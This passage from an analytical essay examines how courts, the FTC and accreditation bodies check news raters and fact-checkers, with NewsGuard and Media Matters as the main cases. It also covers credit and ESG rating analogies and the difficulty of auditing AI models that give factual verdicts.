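Courts have treated verdicts on single items similarly. In 2021, the television journalist John Stossel sued Meta and the fact-checker Science Feedback for labeling one of his videos about climate change "missing context" and another "partly false". He also complained that the fact-checkers had attributed to him a claim about forest fires that he never made. A federal court in California dismissed the case in October 2022. It reasoned that the labels were judgments about the videos, and that calling the process a "fact-check" did not turn each judgment into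 a statement of provable fact.

Stossel also lost on his complaint about the forest fires. It was probably his best argument, because whether a video makes a certain claim is closer to a question of fact than whether it lacks context.

Raters sell their judgments as reliable information and then defend them in court as opinion. This is a little awkward but not really contradictory, because an opinion can be well researched, as a doctor's usually is. The law protects careless opinions as well as careful ones, however, so a rater that wins a defamation case has not shown that its rating was accurate.

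Some statements in a written review can still be challenged in court. If NewsGuard writes in a Nutrition Label that a site hides its owner, a court can check whether the owner's name is on the homepage. NewsGuard's withdrawn accusation that the Free Beacon had invented a partnership between Vot-ER and Epic was also fairly close to a claim that can be proved true or false.

The rest should be protected because, if every low score could lead to a trial, a rater would have to budget for lawyers before marking down a rich outlet. Raters would then be more lenient with rich outlets than with small ones that couldn't afford to sue, and the ratings would partly measure each outlet's legal budget.

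### The demand for NewsGuard's files

The FTC enforces antitrust and consumer-protection law, so it can investigate a rater without proving defamation. On May 20, 2025, it sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The 21-page demand made 31 requests and covered the period since January 2018, the year NewsGuard was founded. The FTC asked for the ratings and the methods behind them, financial reports, the names of customers and the company's communications with them. NewsGuard says the requests also covered reporters' notes and sources.

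Andrew Ferguson criticised NewsGuard before President Trump made him chairman of the FTC. In November 2024, while he was a commissioner, he wrote on X that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index had "led collusive ad-boycotts", possibly in violation of antitrust law. The next month he called for an investigation. In an April 2025 interview about online censorship, he said regulators can audit a company and cost it a lot of money, so the easiest course is to do what the regulators want.

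NewsGuard gave the FTC 41,183 pages, and its lawyers met the agency's staff at least ten times. The two sides disagree about how much the FTC still wanted by January 2026. NewsGuard says a letter from the staff that month repeated the most intrusive demands, and that the staff insisted it still owed everything in the original list. According to Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, the letter narrowed four requests, kept a fifth and treated the other 26 as satisfied. The narrowed request for customers' names excluded private individuals and covered only customers that use the reliability ratings. If Ferguson's description of the letter is accurate, NewsGuard's complaint overstates what remained, although the remaining requests included the customer list, which worried NewsGuard most.

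### The Omnicom order

While NewsGuard was negotiating over its files, the FTC was reviewing Omnicom's $13.5 billion bid for its rival Interpublic. Both companies were potential NewsGuard customers, and their merger would create the world's largest agency group. The FTC approved the deal in June 2025 on condition that the agencies did not bar advertising because of politics, according to Axios' *FTC approves Omnicom, IPG merger* (2025).

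Newsmax complained that this draft would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. NewsGuard reads the draft the same way, because it says its ratings don't depend on an outlet's politics. The final order of September 26, 2025 closed this gap by restricting the use of outside services that judge publishers on "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or on their "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

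The first phrase is strange because it treats accuracy as a viewpoint. Some disputes about accuracy do depend on viewpoint, as the arguments over "Half True" verdicts show, but whether a flood killed four people or 40 does not. The wording also covers ratings whether they are good or bad, so the order would apply to a service that rated every outlet correctly. It would also apply to a conservative service that graded outlets for accuracy.

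The FTC later settled with three other agency groups on terms that let them use such ratings when an advertiser explicitly asks, and it described those terms as "materially identical" to Omnicom's. An advertiser who wants NewsGuard's scores can therefore still get them, so NewsGuard's description of the order as a government blacklist is somewhat too strong. The restriction still matters, because most advertisers leave these choices to their agency and few are likely to request a service that the agency doesn't offer by default.

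Daniel Guarnera, the director of the FTC's competition bureau, had defended the draft, arguing that coordination between agencies could distort public debate as well as competition, and that individual advertisers would keep their freedom to choose. Elise Phillips, policy counsel at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, disagreed, saying that the final order "inserts the government into decisions" about which outlets get advertising money, according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* (2025). Observers quoted in Digiday's *Here are some of the big questions left unanswered* pointed out that the agreement also gives future administrations this power for ten years.

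### NewsGuard's lawsuit

NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson on February 6, 2026. It accused them of violating the First Amendment by retaliating against its journalism, and of making an unreasonably broad demand for documents. It asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the FTC from enforcing the demand and the Omnicom condition while the case continued.

To block the FTC's probe while the case continued, NewsGuard had to show irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later victory could not undo. Judge Dabney Friedrich seemed doubtful at a hearing early in the year, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. NewsGuard's lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, told her that the company had stopped publishing reports on misinformation in domestic advertisements and now covered only foreign misinformation. He also said that complying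 had cost more than 30% of NewsGuard's total revenue. The written complaint gave a similar figure, but as a share of brand-safety revenue alone, so the cost was probably smaller than he suggested.

The FTC's lawyer, Alex Potapov, replied that NewsGuard had waited more than eight months and could have asked the FTC to withdraw the demand. NewsGuard had filed such a petition in January. The FTC rejected it in March in an order written by Ferguson, whom the petition had accused of bad motives. Under FTC procedure, these petitions go to the commissioners first, and only two were in office.

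Ferguson makes some reasonable points in his order. The FTC can't fine anyone for ignoring a demand until a court has ordered them to comply, and every investigation costs its target money. He also wrote that the demand had apparently not affected NewsGuard's speech in nine months. NewsGuard's petition described no change, but Corn-Revere's account of the abandoned reports, if accurate, contradicts him.

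On April 15, 2026, the FTC and a group of states announced action against what they called collusion between the largest advertising agencies (FTC, 2026). Dentsu, WPP and Publicis settled, agreeing not to direct advertisers' money based on judgments about accuracy or journalistic standards unless the advertiser explicitly asks. They also can't consider a publisher's political views unless a client tells them to, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*.

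The FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's files within days, telling Friedrich that the settlements had resolved the issues behind it. The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* celebrated this as the end of the FTC's campaign against the company. But NewsGuard told the court that the settlements had made the harm worse. It no longer had to hand over its files, but three more of its potential customers were now under the same restrictions as Omnicom.

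Friedrich then refused the injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, one of the company's lawyers told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The refusal was without prejudice, so NewsGuard may ask again. It doesn't settle whether the FTC retaliated, and it is weak evidence about the rest of the case.

NewsGuard appealed at once and asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) to expedite the appeal. At the argument on October 6, 2026, the judges also pressed its lawyer about harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

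### Collusion or retaliation

The FTC's theory of harm to competition is serious. An advertising agency that is too cautious about where it places ads normally risks losing clients to its rivals. If all the large agencies agree to avoid the same sites, that risk disappears, and a publisher can't take its business to another agency.

Four agencies that independently decide to buy NewsGuard's scores have not broken antitrust law, even if they all end up avoiding the same sites. The FTC alleged that the agencies agreed on a common brand-safety floor. Such an agreement would restrain competition whether or not the excluded sites deserved their ratings. The agencies settled, so the FTC never had to prove the agreement at trial.

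X made a similar accusation against the World Federation of Advertisers, whose members include many large brands. The two sides settled in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). A settlement is weak evidence of who was right, because a defendant may pay or promise something just to avoid the cost of a trial.

NewsGuard's main answer on competition is that it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools. The FTC suspects companies of using lists to coordinate, and a small firm can supply a list, so this defence is weaker than it would be against a charge of monopoly. A stronger defence would be to show that few advertising decisions depended on NewsGuard's scores, because restricting the scores would then do little for the publishers the FTC wants to help.

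NewsGuard also argues that it did no work with the agencies that settled. This can't be true of Publicis for the whole period since 2018, because Publicis, an early investor, gave its clients access to NewsGuard's lists. It may be true of Publicis in later years, or of Dentsu and WPP.

NewsGuard bases its retaliation claim on Ferguson's public statements, the breadth of the demand, and the change to the Omnicom order after Newsmax complained. The FTC replies that it can't have been punishing companies for their ratings, because it sent 17 such demands, including some to advertising agencies that don't issue ratings. That is a fair point about the investigation as a whole, but it doesn't explain why the demand to NewsGuard was so broad. When Friedrich asked whether any of the others were as broad, Potapov could say only that the one to Media Matters was similar. Several of the others were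 not public.

Both accusations could be true. The agencies might have colluded, and officials might also have targeted NewsGuard because they disliked its scores.

The FTC could have dealt with the collusion and left the ratings alone by forbidding the agencies to agree on a shared list and letting each choose its own rater. Such a rule is harder to enforce, because agencies that all happen to license the same scores can coordinate without discussing it. But the same is true of any popular rating, including one for fraud or pornography, so this doesn't explain why the order singles out judgments about news.

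### The Media Matters case

Media Matters for America, a left-leaning media watchdog, received a similar demand on the same day as NewsGuard and did better in court. In November 2023 it had reported that major companies' advertisements were appearing beside antisemitic posts on X. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued in Texas and, through subsidiaries, in Ireland and Singapore. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri also began investigations. Federal judges in Washington blocked both state investigations as probable retaliation, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The ACLU supported Media Matters in the case.

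In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand too. She wrote that the case "presents a straightforward First Amendment violation", the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reported. In October the D.C. Circuit (2025) refused, by two votes to one, to suspend her order. The majority stressed the case's "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts", according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. Judge Justin Walker, dissenting, regarded Ferguson's statements about his priorities as what "we expect of public servants tasked with enforcing the law". Ferguson later quoted that line against NewsGuard.

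The appeals court heard the full argument on April 13, 2026. A week later the FTC withdrew its demand and tried to drop its own appeal. Media Matters said it would oppose this, and the two sides then reached a binding settlement. The FTC promised never to send Media Matters the same or a substantially similar demand, and stated in writing that the group was not the target of any investigation, according to Media Matters (2026). The court dismissed the appeal on May 4.

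Media Matters called the settlement a "complete and total victory", which is nearly true for Media Matters itself. The settlement helps other raters less because it came before the D.C. Circuit could decide the appeal. The October ruling is still useful to them, but it was a preliminary judgment about who was likely to win.

A separate Supreme Court ruling in spring 2026, in favour of an anti-abortion pregnancy centre, may help more. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reports the group's argument that the ruling confirmed a court's power to block a subpoena before an agency tries to enforce it. If Media Matters is right, left-leaning and conservative groups have the same protection.

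Although the FTC has withdrawn both demands, NewsGuard is in a weaker position than Media Matters because it has no injunction and no promise about future investigations. It also sells ratings to advertisers, so it can lose business from the restrictions on the four agency groups, unlike a group that publishes its research free.

### What these cases can show about the ratings

None of these cases requires a judge to decide whether NewsGuard's scores are accurate. They ask other questions, and some would reveal more about the ratings than others:

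| Type of case | What somebody has to prove | What it could show about a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The rater published a false statement of fact | Whether a specific accusation against an outlet was wrong |
| Retaliation | Officials punished the rater for its speech | Very little, because the First Amendment protects biased ratings too |
| Antitrust | Competitors agreed to restrain trade | Who used the rating, and whether they had agreed to |
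| Deceptive advertising | A company misled customers about its product | Whether the rater follows the methods it advertises |

A court victory for either side would not show whether NewsGuard's ratings are fair. NewsGuard argues, correctly as a matter of law, that the FTC's actions would be unconstitutional even if the ratings were biased against conservatives. And if advertising agencies had agreed to boycott every site scoring below 60, the agreement could be illegal even if each of those sites deserved its score.

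An antitrust case could still produce useful evidence. The FTC asked for each outlet's ratings over time and for internal correspondence about the method. These files might show, for example, whether a chief executive had overruled an analyst who wanted to pass a conservative site, or whether a large customer had complained about a score before it changed. The FTC has 41,183 pages from NewsGuard, but it was looking for evidence of coordinated advertising. Testing the scores would also require someone independent to rate the outlets again, which a subpoena cannot provide.

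The Media Matters litigation has the same limitation. X has argued that Media Matters manufactured the pairings of advertisements and extremist posts by setting up accounts in an unusual way. How often ordinary users saw such pairings matters to the quality of the research, but Sooknanan did not need to determine it, because the government may not retaliate against a report merely for being unrepresentative.

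Consumer-protection law comes closer to testing the quality of a rating. If a rater promises to contact every outlet before failing it on a criterion, a regulator can check whether it did. The regulator needs no opinion about politics to do this, and a broken promise would matter to customers. The check wouldn't show whether the promised method is good.

### Who decides whether an AI model is accurate

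The FTC is also interested in AI models, both as raters and as sources of information. A December 2025 executive order told the agency to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models. In July 2026 the FTC published a draft policy statement on AI accuracy, and critics objected that it would make the government the judge of truth.

The objection is weak when a company has advertised an accuracy rate. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which claimed its software could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC said testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. Running the software on texts of known origin and counting the errors can settle that dispute. A chatbot developer that promised correct answers to 95% of questions about voter registration deadlines could face a similar test, since election offices publish the deadlines.

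The objection is much stronger for contested answers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a president's tariffs have raised prices, and it says they have, by a good deal. To call that answer deceptive, the FTC would need its own view of what the tariffs did. The president appoints the commissioners, so a developer that wanted to avoid an investigation would have an obvious reason to make its chatbot's answer more flattering to the president.

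A regulator could avoid much of this problem by enforcing only a company's specific promises about its product, and only when an outsider can test them. This would leave many false answers unpunished, including some harmful ones. It is probably still the better rule, because a developer can correct a false answer the next day, whereas an official version of the truth would affect every chatbot at once.

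In the Omnicom order, the FTC treated judgments about the truth of news reports as "viewpoints" that an advertising agency should not act on unless a client asks. This makes it harder to defend a broader approach in which the FTC punishes developers for inaccurate answers about the same news. The FTC would be enforcing its own judgments of accuracy while restricting the use of NewsGuard's.

### A government with a stake in the ratings

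Elected officials are among the people fact-checkers rate most often, and they depend on news outlets that raters grade, so any administration has a reason to prefer some ratings to others. Republicans now run the FTC, and Newsmax, which lobbied for the change to the Omnicom order, is one of Trump's favourite outlets. A Democratic administration would also have reasons to protect friendly outlets and to act against a rater that graded them poorly.

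Conservatives have a similar complaint about public money. In a 2024 post, Ferguson objected that the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign propaganda, had funded NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. It would be inconsistent to worry about only one of government funding for raters and government subpoenas.

A regulator should still act if agencies fix prices or a rater lies to its customers, and courts can check whether the regulator is using the law as a pretext. But courts are slow. Media Matters waited almost a year for its settlement, and NewsGuard's appeal was still undecided more than 18 months after the FTC's demand.

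Officials face the greatest difficulty when they try to judge the ratings themselves. A fair test of NewsGuard would have to include outlets that repeated the administration's own claims. If NewsGuard had marked an outlet down for repeating a false claim by the administration, an official who upheld that rating would be admitting that the claim was false.

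## Codes of practice and accreditation

Courts can decide whether a rater broke the law, but a buyer also wants to know whether it does careful work. *Accreditation* means that an outside body has checked a rater against a written standard and approved it. The check can cover the rater's process or its results. For a fact-checker, an assessor can check process by seeing whether it names its funders and has a corrections policy, and results by researching some of its verdicts again and counting the mistakes. A fact-checker could pass a process check and still get a third of its verdicts wrong.

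### Two networks of fact-checkers

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) launched its code of principles in September 2016. Signatories promise nonpartisanship, honest corrections, and transparency about their sources, funding and methods. Outside specialists assess each applicant and the network's advisory board decides whether to accept it, Poynter reported. To keep the badge, a signatory publishes an annual report on how it followed the code, and an external assessor reviews that report, according to the IFCN's *IFCN Fact-Checkers' Code of Principles Signatory*.

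The network also publishes applications and assessors' recommendations, as Poynter (2018) announced, so anyone can see what an assessment involves. Susca (2018) assessed the fact-checking desk of the Irish news site TheJournal.ie for renewal and found it only partially compliant on one section. After the desk made changes, Susca upgraded the mark to compliant.

This is a good way to improve a fact-checker, but it makes the badge harder to interpret, because few applicants need to fail. Suppose 100 organisations apply and 80 of them do sound work. If the assessors pass those 80 and 18 of the other 20, about 82% of badge holders do sound work, barely more than the 80% among all applicants. If they pass only two of the other 20, the figure is about 98%. A buyer therefore needs to know how many applicants were rejected. The IFCN received a record 61 new applications in 2023 and temporarily stopped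 accepting more, according to Dubawa, a Nigerian fact-checker, but a count of applications doesn't show how strict the assessors were. Even a low rejection rate wouldn't prove the assessors were lax, since weak organisations may not apply.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which has reported 60 members, assigns two outside assessors to each applicant. They are journalism professors, researchers or media consultants who know the applicant's country, and they work independently of each other for up to 30 days. A Governance Body then decides on the application. Renewals go through the same process. The network says it pays each assessor €350, so assessors have no financial reason to please the applicant.

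The €350 fee for each assessor pays for little checking. If an assessor's time is worth €40 an hour and redoing a fact-check properly takes four hours, the fee would cover two verdicts, with less than an hour left for everything else. Redoing 20 verdicts would cost €3,200, more than four times what the network now pays both assessors together. Neither network's published procedure requires assessors to redo a set number of verdicts.

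Some assessors do look at the work itself. In the European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *Verified Members* (2023), one assessor of the Serbian fact-checker Istinomer based a favourable comment partly on "random checks of their work". A test of results needs random checks, but the comment includes neither the number of checks nor their findings. The same assessor considered it "obvious" from Istinomer's work that donors had no influence on its editorial policy. Published work can't really show this, because a donor's influence may keep some stories from being written.

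### What happens to a complaint

Under its *Complaints Policy*, the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) considers only whether a signatory has broken its code. It leaves specific complaints, such as a politician's objection to a verdict, to the fact-checker and any national press regulator. The IFCN can respond with a private discussion, a public statement, suspension or, at most, withdrawal of signatory status, after which the organisation can't reapply for two years.

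The policy provides for withdrawal when a signatory has committed a very serious violation, deliberately concealed information in its application, and can't agree on a remedy. Read literally, it would allow at most suspension for a fact-checker that published many careless verdicts but filled in its application honestly. The network may well interpret the rule more loosely.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network comes somewhat closer to reviewing verdicts. According to its *Compliance and Enforcement*, the network normally refuses complaints about a single article, but if its complaints reviewer identifies an error that seriously breaches the code, the reviewer can give the member seven working days to correct it. In more serious cases, the Governance Body must hear from the accused member and obtain an outside assessor's opinion. A finding against the member requires a two-thirds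 majority, and penalties range from a private reprimand to expulsion for three to five years.

Accreditors have a decent reason to stay out of most disputes over verdicts. An accreditor that ruled on every "Half True" would become a fact-checker of last resort, and would have the same difficulty as everyone else with claims in the middle of the scale. But it could count serious errors in clear cases without reopening every close call.

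Fact-checkers also have considerable influence over their own standards. In 2018 the IFCN changed some of its criteria at the request of 42 signatories meeting in Rome. The stated aim was to tighten the rules by demanding more transparency and neutrality. Members of the European network's Governance Body must recuse themselves when their own organisation is under assessment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they may still be reluctant to expel a peer who could judge them next year.

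### Certificates for news outlets

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group based in Paris, started the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) as an alternative way to identify trustworthy outlets. It brought together 130 experts to write a standard, which the European standards body registered in 2019. An outlet answers questions on 130 criteria, such as ownership, revenue and corrections. It can then publish its answers as a "transparency report" and, if it wants a certificate, hire an outside firm to audit them.

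The outlet pays for the audit, although donors sometimes subsidise it, according to the Journalism Trust Initiative's *FAQ*. This creates the conflict of interest that NewsGuard avoids by refusing payment from publishers. As a safeguard, JTI leaves the audits to firms that must meet an international standard for certification bodies, rather than to Reporters Without Borders. But the outlet chooses its auditor and can switch when the certificate expires after two years, so an auditor known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one.

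The auditors look almost entirely at process. AAM, an American certifier, describes the audit as determining whether outlets "have processes in place" for ethical journalism. JTI doesn't fact-check stories, so its auditors don't have to judge contested claims. But an outlet with an excellent corrections procedure could be certified even if it publishes many errors. The auditors would have to sample articles to find this out.

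Far more outlets use the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) than hold its certificate. JTI reports over 2,600 outlets in 135 countries, of which more than 900 have published transparency reports, but doesn't give the number certified. In Ukraine, according to JTI, more than 100 outlets were taking part, 67 had published reports and 12 had certificates. JTI's *Two hundred and fifty media outlets across Latin America* reported that 250 outlets in the region started the process in a year and 14 obtained certificates.

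The gap doesn't mean that the others failed, since many had only just begun and some may not be able to afford an audit. But advertisers should not confuse a published transparency report with a completed audit. An outlet can publish its report whatever its answers are, as long as it answers the mandatory questions, so advertisers learn very little from the report unless they read it.

Certification may soon become more valuable to outlets. JTI's FAQ says that the European Media Freedom Act refers to the standard in its preamble, and that large platforms must give certified outlets notice and a fast appeal before removing their content. If platforms apply the law that way, outlets would have a strong reason to get certified, and their auditors would face more pressure to approve them.

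### Audits of brand-safety companies

The Media Rating Council (MRC), an American nonprofit, has the most demanding checks of these four bodies. It grew out of congressional hearings on broadcast ratings in the 1960s, and about 110 products held its accreditation in mid-2026, according to PPC Land's *Media Rating Council*. Independent accountants audit each product every year. They examine the samples, the data processing and whether the service discloses its methods, according to the MRC's *Audit and Accreditation Process*.

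The audited company pays for the audit, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This favours large firms. Advertisers, agencies and media companies belong to the MRC and vote on accreditation after reading the audit report. These members rely on the numbers, so they have a reason to reject bad ones. The public can't read the audit reports, only a letter listing what the accreditation covers.

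Those letters can still disclose limits that an advertiser wouldn't learn from the MRC logo alone. In July 2026 the Media Rating Council (2026) renewed the accreditation of several measurements by the advertising checker Integral Ad Science (IAS). According to a footnote, IAS can't independently detect fake traffic on Meta's platforms because Meta doesn't give it access to the necessary data.

The MRC also suspended Nielsen's accreditation in September 2021, after finding that May a pattern of undercounting in its national television ratings, estimated at 2% to 6% for adults under 50. PPC Land reports that the suspension gave a rival, Comscore, an opening in the market. But Nielsen could legally continue without accreditation, and in 2004 it had launched a new system in three cities after the MRC refused to approve it. The MRC told the House Oversight Committee (2012) that its process was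 "completely voluntary".

Companies mostly leave the scheme by withdrawing from it. In the MRC's four quarterly lists of decisions from July 2025 to June 2026, nine services lost their accreditation or their place in the queue because the company had withdrawn. They included TikTok, which, according to the Media Rating Council (2026), did not intend to undergo an audit. The only accreditation revoked without a withdrawal was for Nielsen's radio diaries in seven American markets. A company that expects to fail an audit can withdraw first, so the lists can't show how many would have failed.

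No company that sells credibility scores or lean ratings for news outlets appears in any of the four lists. The MRC shows that a commercial rating can be audited in detail every year, but it has not audited the news raters this way.

### Meta's four months of accreditation

The Media Rating Council (MRC) accredited the brand-safety controls on Facebook's and Instagram's main feeds in June 2025, according to its *MRC Accreditation Updates* (2025). The accreditation covered Meta's rules on which content can earn money and its "Brand Safety Error Rate", a published measure of how often the controls fail. This is closer to a check of results than anything the fact-checking networks require, because an auditor can examine how Meta calculated the rate.

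The Media Rating Council (MRC) revoked the accreditation in September because Meta had withdrawn from the process. Meta also lost its older accreditation for video advertisements on Facebook (Media Rating Council, 2025). Daily Research News Online's *Meta Opts Out of MRC Brand Safety Audit* (2025) noted that the new accreditation had lasted less than four months. Meta remained an MRC member and kept its other accreditations.

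The MRC did not report any deterioration in Meta's controls, although the word "revoked" suggests that Meta failed. For advertisers, the only change was that MRC auditors would no longer check those controls. That is still a loss, because a company's own calculation of its error rate is much less convincing without an outside audit. Meta's continuing membership is also awkward because members vote on accreditation, so a company that declines to have its own controls audited could in principle help judge a competitor's.

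By contrast, the Media Rating Council (2026) renewed YouTube's brand-safety accreditation for video advertisements and extended it to Shorts, YouTube's short videos. Zefr, an independent company that labels YouTube content for advertisers, obtained a similar accreditation (Media Rating Council, 2026).

The MRC had meanwhile decided that much of what the industry sold as "brand safety" should not be called that. *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations* (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2025) lets an accredited company that classifies sites by domain, keywords or text call this "brand safety" only if it also analyses the images, video and audio on each page. The company must tell customers about its sampling and other errors, and about any page that inherits its site's classification. Companies had six months to comply.

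A credibility score for a whole outlet has the same limitation, because every article gets the outlet's score. NewsGuard describes its product for advertisers as a brand-safety service, and the MRC's rule would probably stop an accredited company from using that term for outlet scores alone. The disclosure requirement would suit news raters well, since they would have to estimate how often their labels are wrong. None of the disclosure criteria in their rubrics requires a similar estimate from the outlets they judge.

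### What Europe asks of trust indicators

The European Union's Code of Conduct on Disinformation includes commitments for news raters. It began as a voluntary code, and in 2025 the European Commission brought it within the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Companies that sign up to the relevant part agree to help users judge sources, for example with trustworthiness indicators from independent organisations. Signatories that supply these indicators promise to review sources in a transparent, apolitical and unbiased way, apply fully disclosed criteria equally to all sources, and allow independent audits.

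This is a sensible list, and the promise to allow audits goes beyond what most raters offer their customers. But the code doesn't specify what an auditor should measure, and "unbiased" could mean equal average scores for left and right or equal treatment of equal conduct. The law's annual audits apply to very large platforms, and a rater such as NewsGuard, which signed an earlier version of the code in 2022, is far too small to need one. Companies can also leave the code, as Twitter did in 2023.

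The code nevertheless encourages platforms to use independent judgments about the quality of news sources, whereas the FTC's restrictions on advertising agencies discourage their use.

### AI models fall between the codes

None of these schemes has a standard for a chatbot that gives verdicts. JTI's provision on handling AI-generated content responsibly applies to the news outlets being rated. The fact-checking networks accredit organisations, and some of their rules would be hard to apply to a chatbot. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *Code of Standards* requires someone other than the author to edit each investigation before publication. Grok answers within seconds, so no person can edit its verdict first. A second model could review the verdict, but it might make the same mistake.

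The closest existing rules are for advertising. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) applies older MRC standards to AI in the products the council audits, including brand-safety products. Companies must validate their models, monitor them and disclose known errors and biases. The MRC also suggests questions for buyers, including what a model's developers used as the basis of "truth". That would be a good question to ask about any AI fact-checker, since the answer could reveal circular validation. The MRC plans to complete fuller AI standards by early 2027.

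### Lessons from credit and environmental ratings

Credit-rating agencies, an older ratings business, are supervised much more closely than fact-checking and bias-rating services. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. In response, a 2010 US law created an office to examine each registered agency every year, and the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU regulator, began supervising agencies directly in 2011.

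Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings grade a company's conduct on matters such as pollution and working conditions. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters and found that their scores correlated at 0.54 on average, with pairs ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. It attributed 56% of the divergence to raters measuring the same thing differently, 38% to their covering different things and 6% to their weighting those things differently. If news ratings diverge for similar reasons, the number of points each criterion carries matters much less than how an analyst decides that a site has failed it.

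News raters agree with each other fairly well compared with the ESG raters. The correlations in Lin's comparison of outlet ratings ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The largest credit rating agencies agree much more closely, with correlations above 0.9, but this did not protect investors in 2008, when the agencies were often wrong at the same time.

| What is rated | Who mainly pays | What later tests the rating | Dedicated regulator |
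|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | The borrower | Whether the borrower defaults | Yes, in the US and EU |
| Companies' ESG conduct | Investors | Nothing that all raters accept | Yes, in the EU since July 2026 |
| News outlets | Advertisers, platforms and readers | Nothing that all raters accept | No |

Credit rating agencies have to publish how often borrowers in each grade defaulted. If 5% of the borrowers with a top grade default within a year, everybody can see that the grade is too generous. A news rater can't copy this rule directly, because no single event tests an outlet's credibility as a default tests a credit grade. It could still publish its old ratings, its reversals and the reasons for them.

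Rules about conduct are easier to carry over from other rating industries to fact-checking and bias-rating services. The EU's law on ESG ratings, which took effect in July 2026, requires raters to obtain authorisation, disclose their methods and manage conflicts of interest, but it doesn't prescribe a method. American law similarly forbids the Securities and Exchange Commission to regulate the substance of credit ratings or the methodology behind them. The case for keeping officials out of judgments about newspapers is much stronger than it is for credit ratings.

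In the United States, the First Amendment would almost certainly rule out a compulsory licence for fact-checkers, because such a licence would let the government decide who may criticise politicians and the press. Courts might also reject a disclosure requirement. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define categories such as disinformation. Private buyers have more freedom to set conditions. Advertisers and agencies often write MRC accreditation into their contracts, and a platform or AI developer could refuse to license ratings from a company that won't submit to an independent audit.

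### Who audits the auditors

Researchers who study audits of AI systems ran into the same problem of checking the checkers. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in such audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They made six recommendations:

- Require independent audits of AI systems against clearly defined standards.
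- Notify people when an algorithm makes decisions about them.
- Make auditors disclose the key findings so that others can review them.
- Take account of real-world harm, with a standard way to report incidents.
- Involve the people most likely to be harmed.
- Evaluate the auditors themselves and possibly accredit them.

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an annual independent audit and publish the report. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit before using certain hiring software, and began enforcing this in 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there and found published audits from only 18. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it lets employers decide whether their software is covered. A rule requiring audits only of raters that "substantially" influence advertising would create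 the same loophole.

There has been less progress on accrediting the auditors. An international standard published in 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for firms that certify how companies manage their AI systems. It could help a buyer avoid an incompetent auditor, but the certificates these firms issue don't show that a company's chatbot gives true answers. JTI already requires the auditors who assess news outlets to be accredited too.

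The recommendation on disclosure would be the easiest for existing accreditors to adopt. The IFCN already publishes its assessments, but these contain little testing of verdicts. The MRC's auditors do much more testing, but only MRC members, the auditors and the audited company may read the report. Some secrecy is justified, because a spammer could use the full details of a filter to evade it. Publishing an error rate and its sample size would help spammers very little, and advertisers outside the MRC could use both figures.

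## How to test a rater without an answer key

To publish an error rate for a fact-checker, an auditor has to know which of its verdicts are wrong. The auditor can check a verdict about a registration deadline with an election office, but for many verdicts there is no neutral source to consult. No such source lists whether a politician's claim about the causes of inflation is "Half True" or "Mostly False", or what credibility score Fox News deserves. If a critic and a fact-checker disagree about cases like these, the auditor can only add a third opinion.

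This helps explain why accreditors mostly check procedures. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of fact-checking methods, four of the five commitments in the IFCN's code govern how fact-checkers work rather than what they produce. Outsiders know little about how the assessments work. In *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, Gehrke and Heinrich (2026) interviewed 16 assessors and advisory board members from the two fact-checking networks, because earlier research had mostly looked at the fact-checkers themselves.

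### Six partial tests

The simplest test is blind re-rating, in which an auditor gives a rater some of its old items without the original judgments and compares the new ratings with the old ones. If a second NewsGuard analyst scores the same outlet 20 points lower than the first, at least one of the scores is unreliable. But consistency doesn't show that the scores are right. AI models are easy to test this way and often do badly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 models grade chatbot answers ten times each, and found that the grades varied between runs and bunched near the top of the scale.

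Comparing a rater with other raters helps find disputed items, which somebody can then investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially among AI models. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models sorted 90 astronomy questions by what had since become of them. The human readers agreed at a kappa of only 0.17, while pairs of models reached between 0.20 and 0.71. Somebody who saw only the models' results might have thought the labels fairly reliable.

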